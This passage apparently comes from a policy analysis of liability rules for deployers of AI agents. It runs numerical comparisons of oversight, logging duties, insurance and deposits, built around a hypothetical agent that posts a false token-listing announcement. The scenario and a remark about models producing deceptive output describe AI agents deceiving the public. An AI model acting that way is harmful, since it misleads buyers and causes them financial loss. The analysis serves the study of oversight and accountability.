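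| Oversight without logs | 2% | 20% | $8,000 |
| No oversight or logs, but missing logs count against the deployer | 10% | 90% | $180,000 |

Oversight with logs costs $30,000 and would prevent $160,000 of expected harm, but it reduces the deployer's expected liability by only $4,000, so the deployer will not pay for it. Doubling the damages would raise the saving to only $8,000. This oversight would save the deployer money only if a court awarded more than 7.5 times the buyers' loss, or $15,000,000.

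The deployer might instead hire a reviewer who leaves no record. Even if that also cost $30,000, the deployer would be $2,000 better off, because expected liability would fall by $32,000. The agent would be safer, but buyers would usually go uncompensated, and nobody could reconstruct what went wrong.

Strict liability still encourages safeguards that reduce harm without giving victims more evidence, such as a block on posts that mention exchange listings. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish such preventive measures from monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make detection more likely. They also focus on deliberate wrongs by employees, whom the fear of punishment can deter. Agent logs instead reduce harm mainly by helping staff notice a problem and stop the agent.

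Negligence can give deployers a stronger reason than strict liability to keep their agents overseeable, because a careful deployer's logs help its defense. If the deployer in the token case can prove that it reviewed every post, it owes no damages and pays only the $30,000 for oversight. Without oversight, its expected damages are $40,000, even though buyers win only 20% of the time when the agent keeps no logs, so oversight is cheaper. But a negligence rule has this effect only if the court can recognize good oversight, and buyers harmed by a well-supervised agent get nothing.

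### Making missing records count

A legislature could keep strict liability and let missing logs count against the deployer. If buyers could then prove their case 90% of the time with or without logs, oversight would reduce the deployer's expected liability from $180,000 to $36,000 and save far more than it costs. On these figures, oversight would still save the deployer money as long as buyers won more than 33% of the cases in which it kept no logs.

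Courts already draw conclusions from missing evidence in some cases. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality.

Rules that penalize the loss of evidence may not help when a deployer never made any logs. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that loses electronic records faces sanctions only if it should have preserved them for a current or expected lawsuit. A federal court can tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A deployer that turned off logging on the first day, long before any dispute, would probably avoid all of these sanctions, including the jury instruction.

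English law goes further if the defendant had a duty to make the record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a former crew member blamed his hearing loss on noise aboard his employer's ships. The company had never measured the noise, although it had a duty to. The Court of Appeal held that a court should view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically, because the employer's failure had made the case hard to prove. If deployers had a legal duty to log their agents' actions, courts could apply the same reasoning to them.

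Yao would require whichever developer or deployer controls the logging system to preserve prompts, tool use, approvals, permissions and system state in a form that reveals tampering. If logs were missing or selective, a court could infer that they were unfavorable to that party or require it to disprove the claim. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act for consumers, would similarly make agent providers responsible for failing to maintain required logs. IMDA's group also discussed presumptions as an alternative to strict liability.

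A presumption against deployers without records could be unfair to one that lost them in a server failure, so deployers should be able to rebut it with other evidence. Logs can also contain private messages and passwords, so keeping them indefinitely is risky. The duty to keep records should depend on what the agent can do. The deployer of an agent that schedules meetings might need to keep a list of its changes for only a month, while the deployer of one that can spend $300,000 and post to the public should keep far more records for far longer.

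#### Articles 9 and 10 of the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive combines disclosure duties with presumptions. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proving a defect, the damage and the link between them on the claimant, but it requires courts to presume a defect in three situations:

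- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage they suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

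Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company may have to compile existing data into a readable form, but it cannot disclose logs it never kept. The presumption for breaking a safety requirement partly fills this gap. According to the directive's recitals, the presumption applies when a product lacks the logging capability that the law requires. The incentive to keep logs therefore depends on another law requiring them.

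These provisions would not help the token buyers, because the directive excludes pure economic loss and covers a deployer only if it counts as a manufacturer. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have come closer to helping them by letting courts order users of high-risk AI systems, as well as providers, to disclose evidence. If a user or provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty of care at issue.

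### Statutory duties to keep logs and supervise

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and let people oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output and stop it safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

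The Act set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027, at the latest, for the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading or promoting assets. The deployer in the token case would therefore have no duty under these provisions even after they take effect. The Act also relies on regulators to impose fines and gives victims no separate right to damages.

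US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the AI AGENT Act for consumer-facing agents. According to The Regulatory Review, the act would require agents to keep records of their actions and operate under documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity and interact with online platforms. Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). CBS News described the proposal as a draft in June, while The Regulatory Review refers to it as introduced.

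A documented authorization would help in a dispute like the one over the $900 jacket, because it would show whether the user had set a $90 limit. It would help strangers less, as in the token case. The deployer there runs an agent for its own trading, so the agent may not count as consumer-facing. Even if it did, the record would show only that the deployer had allowed it to trade and post. A records law would give the deployer a strong reason to keep logs only if it specified what happens in a private lawsuit when the records are missing.

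### Giving up control to avoid liability

Many proposals make liability depend on control, which seems fair because people should not have to pay for things they could not affect. But if liability depends on the control a deployer actually has when the harm occurs, the deployer can avoid liability by giving up control.

Suppose the solvent deployer in the token case is strictly liable only while it can direct or stop the agent. If it keeps control and oversees the agent well, it expects to pay $70,000. If it deletes its password and lets the agent run alone, it pays nothing, although the expected harm rises from $40,000 to $200,000. Yao's comparison with an independent contractor also creates an incentive to give up control, but a weaker one.

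A better rule would base liability on whether the deployer, when it set the agent running, could have kept the ability to approve its posts and stop it. Deleting the password later would not end that liability, just as the last keeper of an abandoned animal remains liable under the Animals Act. The deployer would then expect to pay $200,000 without oversight and $70,000 with it, so it would keep control.

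*Delegation Rights* suggests placing responsibility on the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Which party that is can depend on the date a court considers. A deployer that has deleted its password is badly positioned by the day of the fraud, even though it was well positioned when it launched the agent. To prevent deployers from escaping responsibility this way, a court would have to consider the launch date as well.

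Liability based on the power to take control also needs a limit, because many companies could intervene in some way. A server company could inspect every program it hosts, and a payment firm could demand reports on every agent that uses it. If they were liable for not doing so, they might monitor all their customers or refuse to serve agents. The rule should therefore apply mainly to those who launch an agent for their own purposes. A deployer that sells its agent to a competent buyer who takes over supervision should also be able to transfer responsibility for what happens later.

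*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that hold and earn cryptocurrency, warns against making an agent's creator or operator, whom it calls the sponsor, fully liable. Sponsors would then control their agents closely, it argues, and so limit what the agents could achieve.

But a form of control can cost more than it saves, even under full liability. If oversight in the token case cost $250,000 a year instead of $30,000, a strictly liable deployer would expect to pay $290,000 with it and $200,000 without it. The deployer would leave the agent unsupervised and pay for the harm, or not run the agent at all if it earned less than $200,000. The concern in *The Agent Economy* is more convincing if courts award damages far above the actual loss, or if an agent produces large benefits that its deployer cannot charge for.

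### Reduced damages and immunity

Arlen and Kraakman recommend combining strict liability with duties to monitor, investigate and report. A firm would always pay a penalty for a detected wrong, but much more if it had neglected those duties. The lower penalty would equal the harm divided by the probability of detection under good monitoring, so that the firm's average payment matched the harm it caused.

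Under this rule, a deployer that kept logs in the token case would owe about $2,220,000 ($2,000,000 divided by 90%). A deployer without logs could owe $10,000,000 ($2,000,000 divided by 20%). The first deployer would expect to pay $40,000 a year in damages and the second $200,000, so oversight would again pay for itself. Because $10,000,000 is far more than the buyers lost, a legislature might prefer to send the excess to the state or to a fund for other victims.

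Reducing ordinary damages for deployers that keep logs works less well. If a deployer with logs owed only half the buyers' loss, it would expect to pay $18,000 a year in damages, compared with $40,000 without oversight. That $22,000 saving would be less than the $30,000 cost of oversight. The law would have to cut damages by more than 72% before oversight saved the deployer money, and buyers would then bear most of their loss even when they won.

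Reporting an incident raises a further problem because the harm has already happened. Suppose the deployer discovers the false announcement before anyone has connected it to the agent. If it reports the incident, it owes $2,000,000. If it says nothing, it faces a 20% chance of owing that sum, or $400,000 on average. Reporting would be cheaper on average only if a deployer caught staying silent owed more than $10,000,000.

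Since 1991, the US Sentencing Guidelines have reduced criminal fines for companies that have effective compliance programs or report their own offenses. Arlen and Kraakman supported the basic idea but concluded that the guidelines did not create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

Other proposals offer developers immunity. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses two bills from 2025. California's SB 813 would have let private organizations licensed by the state's attorney general audit and certify developers. A certified developer would have had a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers from liability for errors their products made when used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and financial advisers. To qualify, developers would have had to publish detailed information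 about those products. The professionals would have remained responsible.

Haykel points out that private auditors would depend on developers for business and might compete by being lenient. An audit could also go out of date within months as models improved, and developers with the worst safety practices might not take part. A deeper problem is that complete immunity leaves a certified company with no liability for further oversight to reduce. The company then has a reason to stay careful only if it might lose its certificate.

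A high enough cap on damages would preserve some of the incentive for oversight. With the same costs and risks as in the token case, and buyers who could always prove their case, oversight would save the deployer money only if the cap were above $375,000. Haykel also suggests limiting immunity to claims by customers who chose the product and leaving companies liable to outsiders. That version would suit the token case better, since the buyers never agreed to give up legal rights in exchange for safety audits.

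### Human overseers in name only

Making professionals responsible for an AI product's errors gives them a reason to check its work, but they may not be able to. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

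In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame because watching the road was her job, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for failing to guard against the boredom and overconfidence that come with watching an automated system for hours.

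Haykel reports that having a human driver has repeatedly helped makers of automated vehicles avoid liability. In August 2025, however, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Haykel expects this defense to be less available for AI agents, which often run without supervision. That could give companies a reason to add a nominal human overseer with little power to prevent harm.

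A reviewer who must approve 2,000 posts in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little to check whether an exchange has agreed to list a token. If the reviewer is an employee, blaming them may not protect the deployer, because an employer is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness. The deployer is more likely to escape liability by blaming the overseer when the overseer is a customer who has to approve the agent's actions.

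US rules on shared fault can then determine whether the customer recovers anything. By Haykel's count, five jurisdictions bar any claimant who was even slightly at fault, and 12 states reduce the award by the claimant's share of the fault. Another 33 states also reduce the award, but bar the claim once the claimant's share reaches 50% (ten states) or 51% (23 states). Suppose an agent sends $10,000 to the wrong supplier after its user clicked "approve" without reading the details, and a jury splits the fault equally between the user and the developer. The user would recover $5,000 in the 23 states with a 51% threshold and nothing in the ten with a 50% threshold.

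A court should ask whether the overseer had enough time, information and authority to stop the harm. Deployers could test this in the way airports test their screeners. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans and record whether screeners notice them. A deployer could insert false announcements into its review queue, with safeguards to prevent their publication, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer approved 80 out of 100, the deployer could hardly claim that the review was real oversight.

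### Whether liability changes behavior

There is good evidence that liability influences what people do, but less agreement on how much it improves safety. Many US states adopted no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only for more serious injuries. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 10%, presumably because drivers had less reason to be careful. Other researchers found no clear effect.

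Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice but their family members could. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less intensive treatment, and the researchers found no sign that this harmed those patients. Liability therefore changed what doctors did, but at least some of the extra treatment may have served mainly to protect doctors from lawsuits. A deployer might likewise respond to liability with long warnings and needless approval requests.

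Compulsory logs can improve compliance with the rule they track without reducing harm. Since December 2017, US rules have required most long-distance truckers to record their driving hours electronically. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers then obeyed the limits on those hours more often, but crashes did not fall. Drivers for small firms also committed more unsafe-driving violations, including speeding, apparently to make up for lost time. Similarly, if a law required deployers to record only an agent's trades, they might supervise the trades well and neglect the agent's public statements.

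Incentives to report problems seem to work better when a company expects someone else to find the problems. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied a US program that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them. This is consistent with Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, since a company gains less from silence when it is likely to be caught anyway.

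There is little direct evidence on how liability rules affect the way deployers supervise AI agents, because courts have decided few cases and nobody has yet measured the effect. The large US banks' new restrictions and terms are an early indication of how firms respond to uncertainty about who will pay. They reduced the banks' own risk but did not make agents easier to supervise.

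## Who can pay

A $2,000,000 award fully deters only a deployer that has $2,000,000 to lose, and the deployer in the token case has $100,000. A person or company with too few assets to pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof. Its victims go unpaid, and it has less reason to prevent the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 would lose everything they own whether they caused a $30,000 loss or a $100,000 loss, so the additional $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are.

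In the token case, oversight costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a false announcement from 10% to 2%. If the deployer can lose at most an amount *A*, oversight lowers its expected liability by 8% of *A*. Oversight therefore saves the deployer money only if

0.08 × *A* > $30,000, or *A* > $375,000

The table assumes strict liability that covers financial loss, and buyers who can always prove their case.

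| What the deployer can lose | Expected liability without oversight | Expected liability with oversight | Saving | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own $100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
| The $300,000 wallet only | $30,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 | No |
| Both, $400,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 | Just |
| The whole loss, $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | Yes |

The $400,000 is enough only if the deployer thinks of the wallet as its own money. To have $375,000 at stake, it must value the wallet at $275,000 or more, about 92% of its balance. A deployer that received the money as a gift and can spend it freely might value it that highly. But if the deployer keeps only a fifth of the wallet and the rest goes back to the funder, it has $160,000 at stake, and oversight saves it $12,800.

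The deployer also has too little reason to keep the agent switched off. Without oversight, the agent costs strangers $200,000 a year on average, but the deployer expects to pay only $10,000 of that, so it will run any agent that earns more than $10,000 a year. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Negligence law reduces the problem because a careful deployer owes nothing. Oversight then saves the deployer the full 10% of *A*, and the break-even point falls to $300,000, which is still three times what the deployer owns.

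### Adding a defendant with more money

If the developer is jointly liable, the buyers can collect their full $2,000,000 from it. But the developer's right to contribution does little to make the deployer more careful, because the deployer loses the same $100,000 whether it owes $2,000,000 to the buyers or $1,000,000 to the developer.

The developer's incentive is much stronger. Even if it recovered $400,000 from the deployer and the wallet, it would bear $1,600,000 of each loss. It would expect to pay $160,000 a year for an unsupervised agent and $32,000 for a supervised one. It would therefore gain by making the deployer buy oversight, or even by buying it itself. A funder liable for the same sum would have the same reason to insist on oversight before sending any money.

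Shavell notes that extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can require logs and an approval step as a condition of access, but a developer that has released its model for download cannot.

Wealthy companies may also respond by leaving the riskiest business to companies with few assets. When a 1990 US law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners quickly began reorganizing to reduce their exposure.

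### Compulsory insurance

A deployer with few assets will rarely choose to buy enough insurance. Full cover in the token case would cost at least $40,000 a year with oversight and $200,000 without it. A deployer with only $100,000 of its own to lose would spend 95% of the premium on covering losses it would not have to bear.

A law could require deployers to carry the insurance, as most US states require of drivers. The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the deployer is. If the insurer can, adding oversight cuts the premium by $160,000, so the deployer adds it. The deployer then pays $70,000 a year in total and runs the agent only if the agent earns more than that, which is the right result for society.

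If the insurer cannot observe how careful the deployer is, a fully insured deployer gains nothing by reviewing posts. The insurer will expect this and charge a premium of $200,000, which a deployer with $100,000 cannot pay. Deployers that can afford the premium may take less care than they would without insurance, because an uninsured deployer at least risks its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds that paying the premium also leaves a person with less to lose.

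Compulsory insurance can also exclude people whose agents are worth running. Suppose a supervised agent would earn $90,000 over the year. The agent is worth running, but a deployer who has only $50,000 when the $70,000 is due cannot run it.

The amount of insurance the law requires also matters. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York cab hit a pedestrian. The cab's owner had allegedly split the fleet among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance per cab. The state's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts alleged. For AI agents, compulsory cover of $500,000 would be enough to make oversight worthwhile, since a well-informed insurer would cut the premium by $40,000 in return, but the buyers would still bear most of their loss.

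Cyber insurance gives some evidence on whether insurers can observe and improve how careful their policyholders are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and according to the same report, scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurers improve security.

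Cyber insurers commonly offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount on a $200,000 premium would save the token deployer $50,000, which is more than the cost of oversight. On the $50,000 premium for $500,000 of cover, it would save only $12,500, so the deployer would rather pay the full premium than pay for oversight.

### What insurers cover in 2026

According to Trout and colleagues, by March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to losses caused by AI agents came from "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers did not price these policies for AI agents, and a policyholder may learn only after a loss whether the insurer will pay.

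Many insurers are now excluding AI from liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, issued wording that lets US insurers exclude generative AI, defined broadly enough to include agents, from general liability policies starting in January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through both general liability policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

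Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies instead. But a cyber policy usually requires a security event, such as unauthorized access, and an agent can cause a loss while using only the access its deployer gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that if an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat this as a non-cyber event. A typical cyber policy probably wouldn't cover losses from the false announcement in the token case, since nobody hacked anything.

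There is a small market for insurance specifically for AI. The table draws mainly on *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares insurers' public statements about their products. An actual policy may cover less than those statements suggest.

| Insurer or product | Position on AI losses |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Covers failures of AI agents, with limits up to $50 million; ties cover to an audit against its own standard |
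| Armilla | Covers liability for AI errors, including false output, up to $25 million |
| Apollo | Covers liability for autonomous systems and agents |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Backs a company's guarantee to its customers that an AI model will perform as promised |
| QBE | Cyber policies still pay when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident |
| W. R. Berkley | Has filed a broad exclusion of AI from directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies |
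| AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others | Have filed their own AI exclusions |

AIUC's standard is the clearest example of a safety condition. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in tests that auditors repeat every quarter. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to go further by monitoring all of a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

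Logging and human approval are not yet standard insurance conditions. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask whether an agent only recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and how often reviewers override it. Asking about overrides could help insurers identify a reviewer who approves everything. They also recommend requiring logs of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool use, so that claims adjusters do not have to rely on the policyholder's account. The lead author works for AIUC, which would gain if other insurers adopted detailed standards, but following the recommendations would also help courts reconstruct losses.

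Insurers have little loss history on which to base prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing prices on the agent's own recorded behavior, where the deployer uses it, and how much customers could lose. A deployer that kept no logs could not buy such a policy, so deployers would have a reason to keep logs before any lawsuit.

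### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 supervised agents like the one in the token case, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $2,000,000 loss. It expects 20 claims a year, or $40 million. If the agents fail independently, it will face no more than 30 claims, or $60 million, in about 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and a flaw in it means that in any year either all of them fail or none do. The average loss is still $40 million a year, but the insurer now has a 2% chance each year of owing $2 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $2 billion at risk, each deployer's premium rises from $40,000 to $140,000.

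Real agents fall between these extremes because deployers give them different instructions and tools. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market, according to Trout and colleagues, who point out that many companies keep a second provider's model as a backup. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but not when the model keeps running and produces deceptive output.

Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers losses across many policyholders from one model's failure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. In the token case, such an exclusion could defeat the claim if the lie came from the model's own tendencies. To keep its cover, the deployer would have to argue that the real cause was its own failure to require approval. Nobody could settle that dispute without good logs.

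Insurers can price one agent's mistakes much better than a flaw that thousands of agents share. The developer is better placed to insure the shared flaw because its own tests are the best evidence of how likely the flaw is. The private market as a whole could probably absorb a $2 billion loss. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, with government support for anything larger.

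### Deposits and stakes

The law could instead require a deployer, or its backer, to set money aside before the agent starts. A deployer with $100,000 would need another $275,000 at stake to reach the break-even point. If the funder posted that sum, oversight would save the funder $22,000 a year and the deployer $8,000. These savings equal the $30,000 that oversight costs, so with a slightly larger deposit both could gain by sharing that cost.

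A deposit's one advantage over insurance is that it works even if nobody can observe the deployer's care. Its main disadvantage is that it ties up far more money than the average loss. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause millions in losses but causes only about $100,000 on average. Someone willing to pay that $100,000 ought to be allowed to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement might exclude them. At 5% interest, a $2 million deposit for the token agent would cost $100,000 a year, while insurance for a supervised agent would cost $40,000.

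*The Agent Economy* proposes that an agent's sponsor, by which it means the creator or operator, be liable at first. As the market matured, agents' insurance and stakes (cryptocurrency posted as collateral) would replace the sponsor's liability. An agent with a poor reputation would have to post a larger stake. After paying a victim, the insurer could try to recover the money from the sponsor, an auditor or the agent's stake.

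The paper proposes moving away from sponsor liability because liable sponsors "will maintain tight control". For anyone who wants people to be able to oversee agents, that control is a reason to keep sponsors liable. If sponsors are no longer liable, the insurer has to control the agent instead, which it can do only if it can observe and restrict the agent.

The proposal would also let agents pledge their reputation instead of money, but victims can't collect damages from a reputation. An agent can also create a new identity at any time, so the threat of a bad reputation is weak unless newcomers have to post a large stake. Cryptocurrency is risky collateral, especially if it includes the token the agent is promoting, because a collapse in the token's price would harm buyers and shrink the collateral at the same time. A program that holds the stake can't determine by itself whether an exchange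 agreed to list a token, so a court or arbitrator would have to decide and be able to order payment.

### The Roman *peculium*

Roman law capped what a head of household owed for a slave's dealings at the value of a fund called the *peculium*. A modern version would limit the deployer's liability to the agent's wallet. Buyers would have a clear claim to the $300,000, and the deployer could experiment without risking its home.

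However, $300,000 at stake is too little to make oversight worthwhile. The deployer could also move profits out of the wallet every night. Roman law partly dealt with this by counting assets that the head of the household fraudulently removed, and by making him liable for any benefit he received from the deal. A modern law would need both rules and a minimum balance of more than $375,000, which would make the fund much like a deposit.

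The *peculium* is also a poor precedent for compensating the token buyers, because it mainly covered contracts. If a slave committed a wrong such as theft, the head of the household generally had to pay the damages or hand over the slave, but handing over a copy of an AI agent's software would not compensate anyone.

### Compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel calls this approach the "net" and sees speed as its advantage. Funds can also cover victims when the party that harmed them has no money or insurance. Shavell cites the funds that New York and New Jersey set up for people hurt by uninsured drivers.

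Without further rules, a fund does little to prevent harm. If 1,000 deployers share the cost of a fund equally, a deployer that drops oversight saves $30,000 and adds $160,000 to the fund's expected payments, but its own contribution rises by only $160. Yao similarly warns that insurance settles who pays but encourages carelessness unless liability still depends on how the parties behaved. A fund could charge more for agents without logs or approval steps, and recover its payments from careless deployers that can afford to repay them.

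A fund for financial losses would attract many more claims than one for injuries. New Zealand has run a national no-fault scheme since 1974, but it covers personal injury. If a fund repaid everyone who lost money on a token an agent traded, people could gamble at other deployers' expense. The fund would have to limit payments to victims of fraud, theft or similar wrongs, and somebody would have to decide whether the agent's conduct qualified.

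### Caps on liability

A legal cap on damages affects incentives in the same way as a lack of assets. A $1,000,000 cap would make no difference to a deployer with $100,000, but it would reduce a wealthy developer's reason to fix its model.

A cap can still help victims if it makes insurance available. With compulsory insurance and a $500,000 cap, the buyers would be sure to collect $500,000, more than the $400,000 they could collect in the original case. A well-informed insurer's discount for good oversight would still make oversight worthwhile. But the buyers would give up the chance to recover the other $1,500,000, so this arrangement makes sense only where no richer party would be liable.

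The US Price-Anderson Act takes a similar approach to nuclear power. It caps liability for an accident but requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if losses exceed that insurance. A shared pool for AI developers could cover losses from a flaw that affects thousands of agents at once, and it would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

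### Punitive damages for losses nobody could pay

Some losses could bankrupt even a large developer. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a company has no financial reason to prevent further harm once the damages would exceed its assets plus any plausible insurance. Weil would therefore make companies pay earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). According to the Institute for Law & AI, courts would award them in "near miss" cases, where the company can afford to pay for the actual harm but the same risk could have caused a disaster.

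*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that punitive damages are meant to make companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in losses, and the developer is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. If the same flaw also has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $2,000,000 loss like the token buyers', a court could make up the $90 million difference by adding $1.8 billion to that smaller award ($90 million divided by 5%).

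US courts would resist an award of that size. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. This one would be 900 times the buyers' loss. The court would also need credible estimates of both probabilities, and a small error in the estimated chance of disaster would change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. Weil acknowledges that the method also works poorly for risks that are unlikely to produce a near miss first.

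Weil's approach combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk Weil gave at Harvard College (2026). For the deployer in the token case, the insurance requirement would matter far more than punitive damages, because an ordinary award already takes everything the deployer owns.
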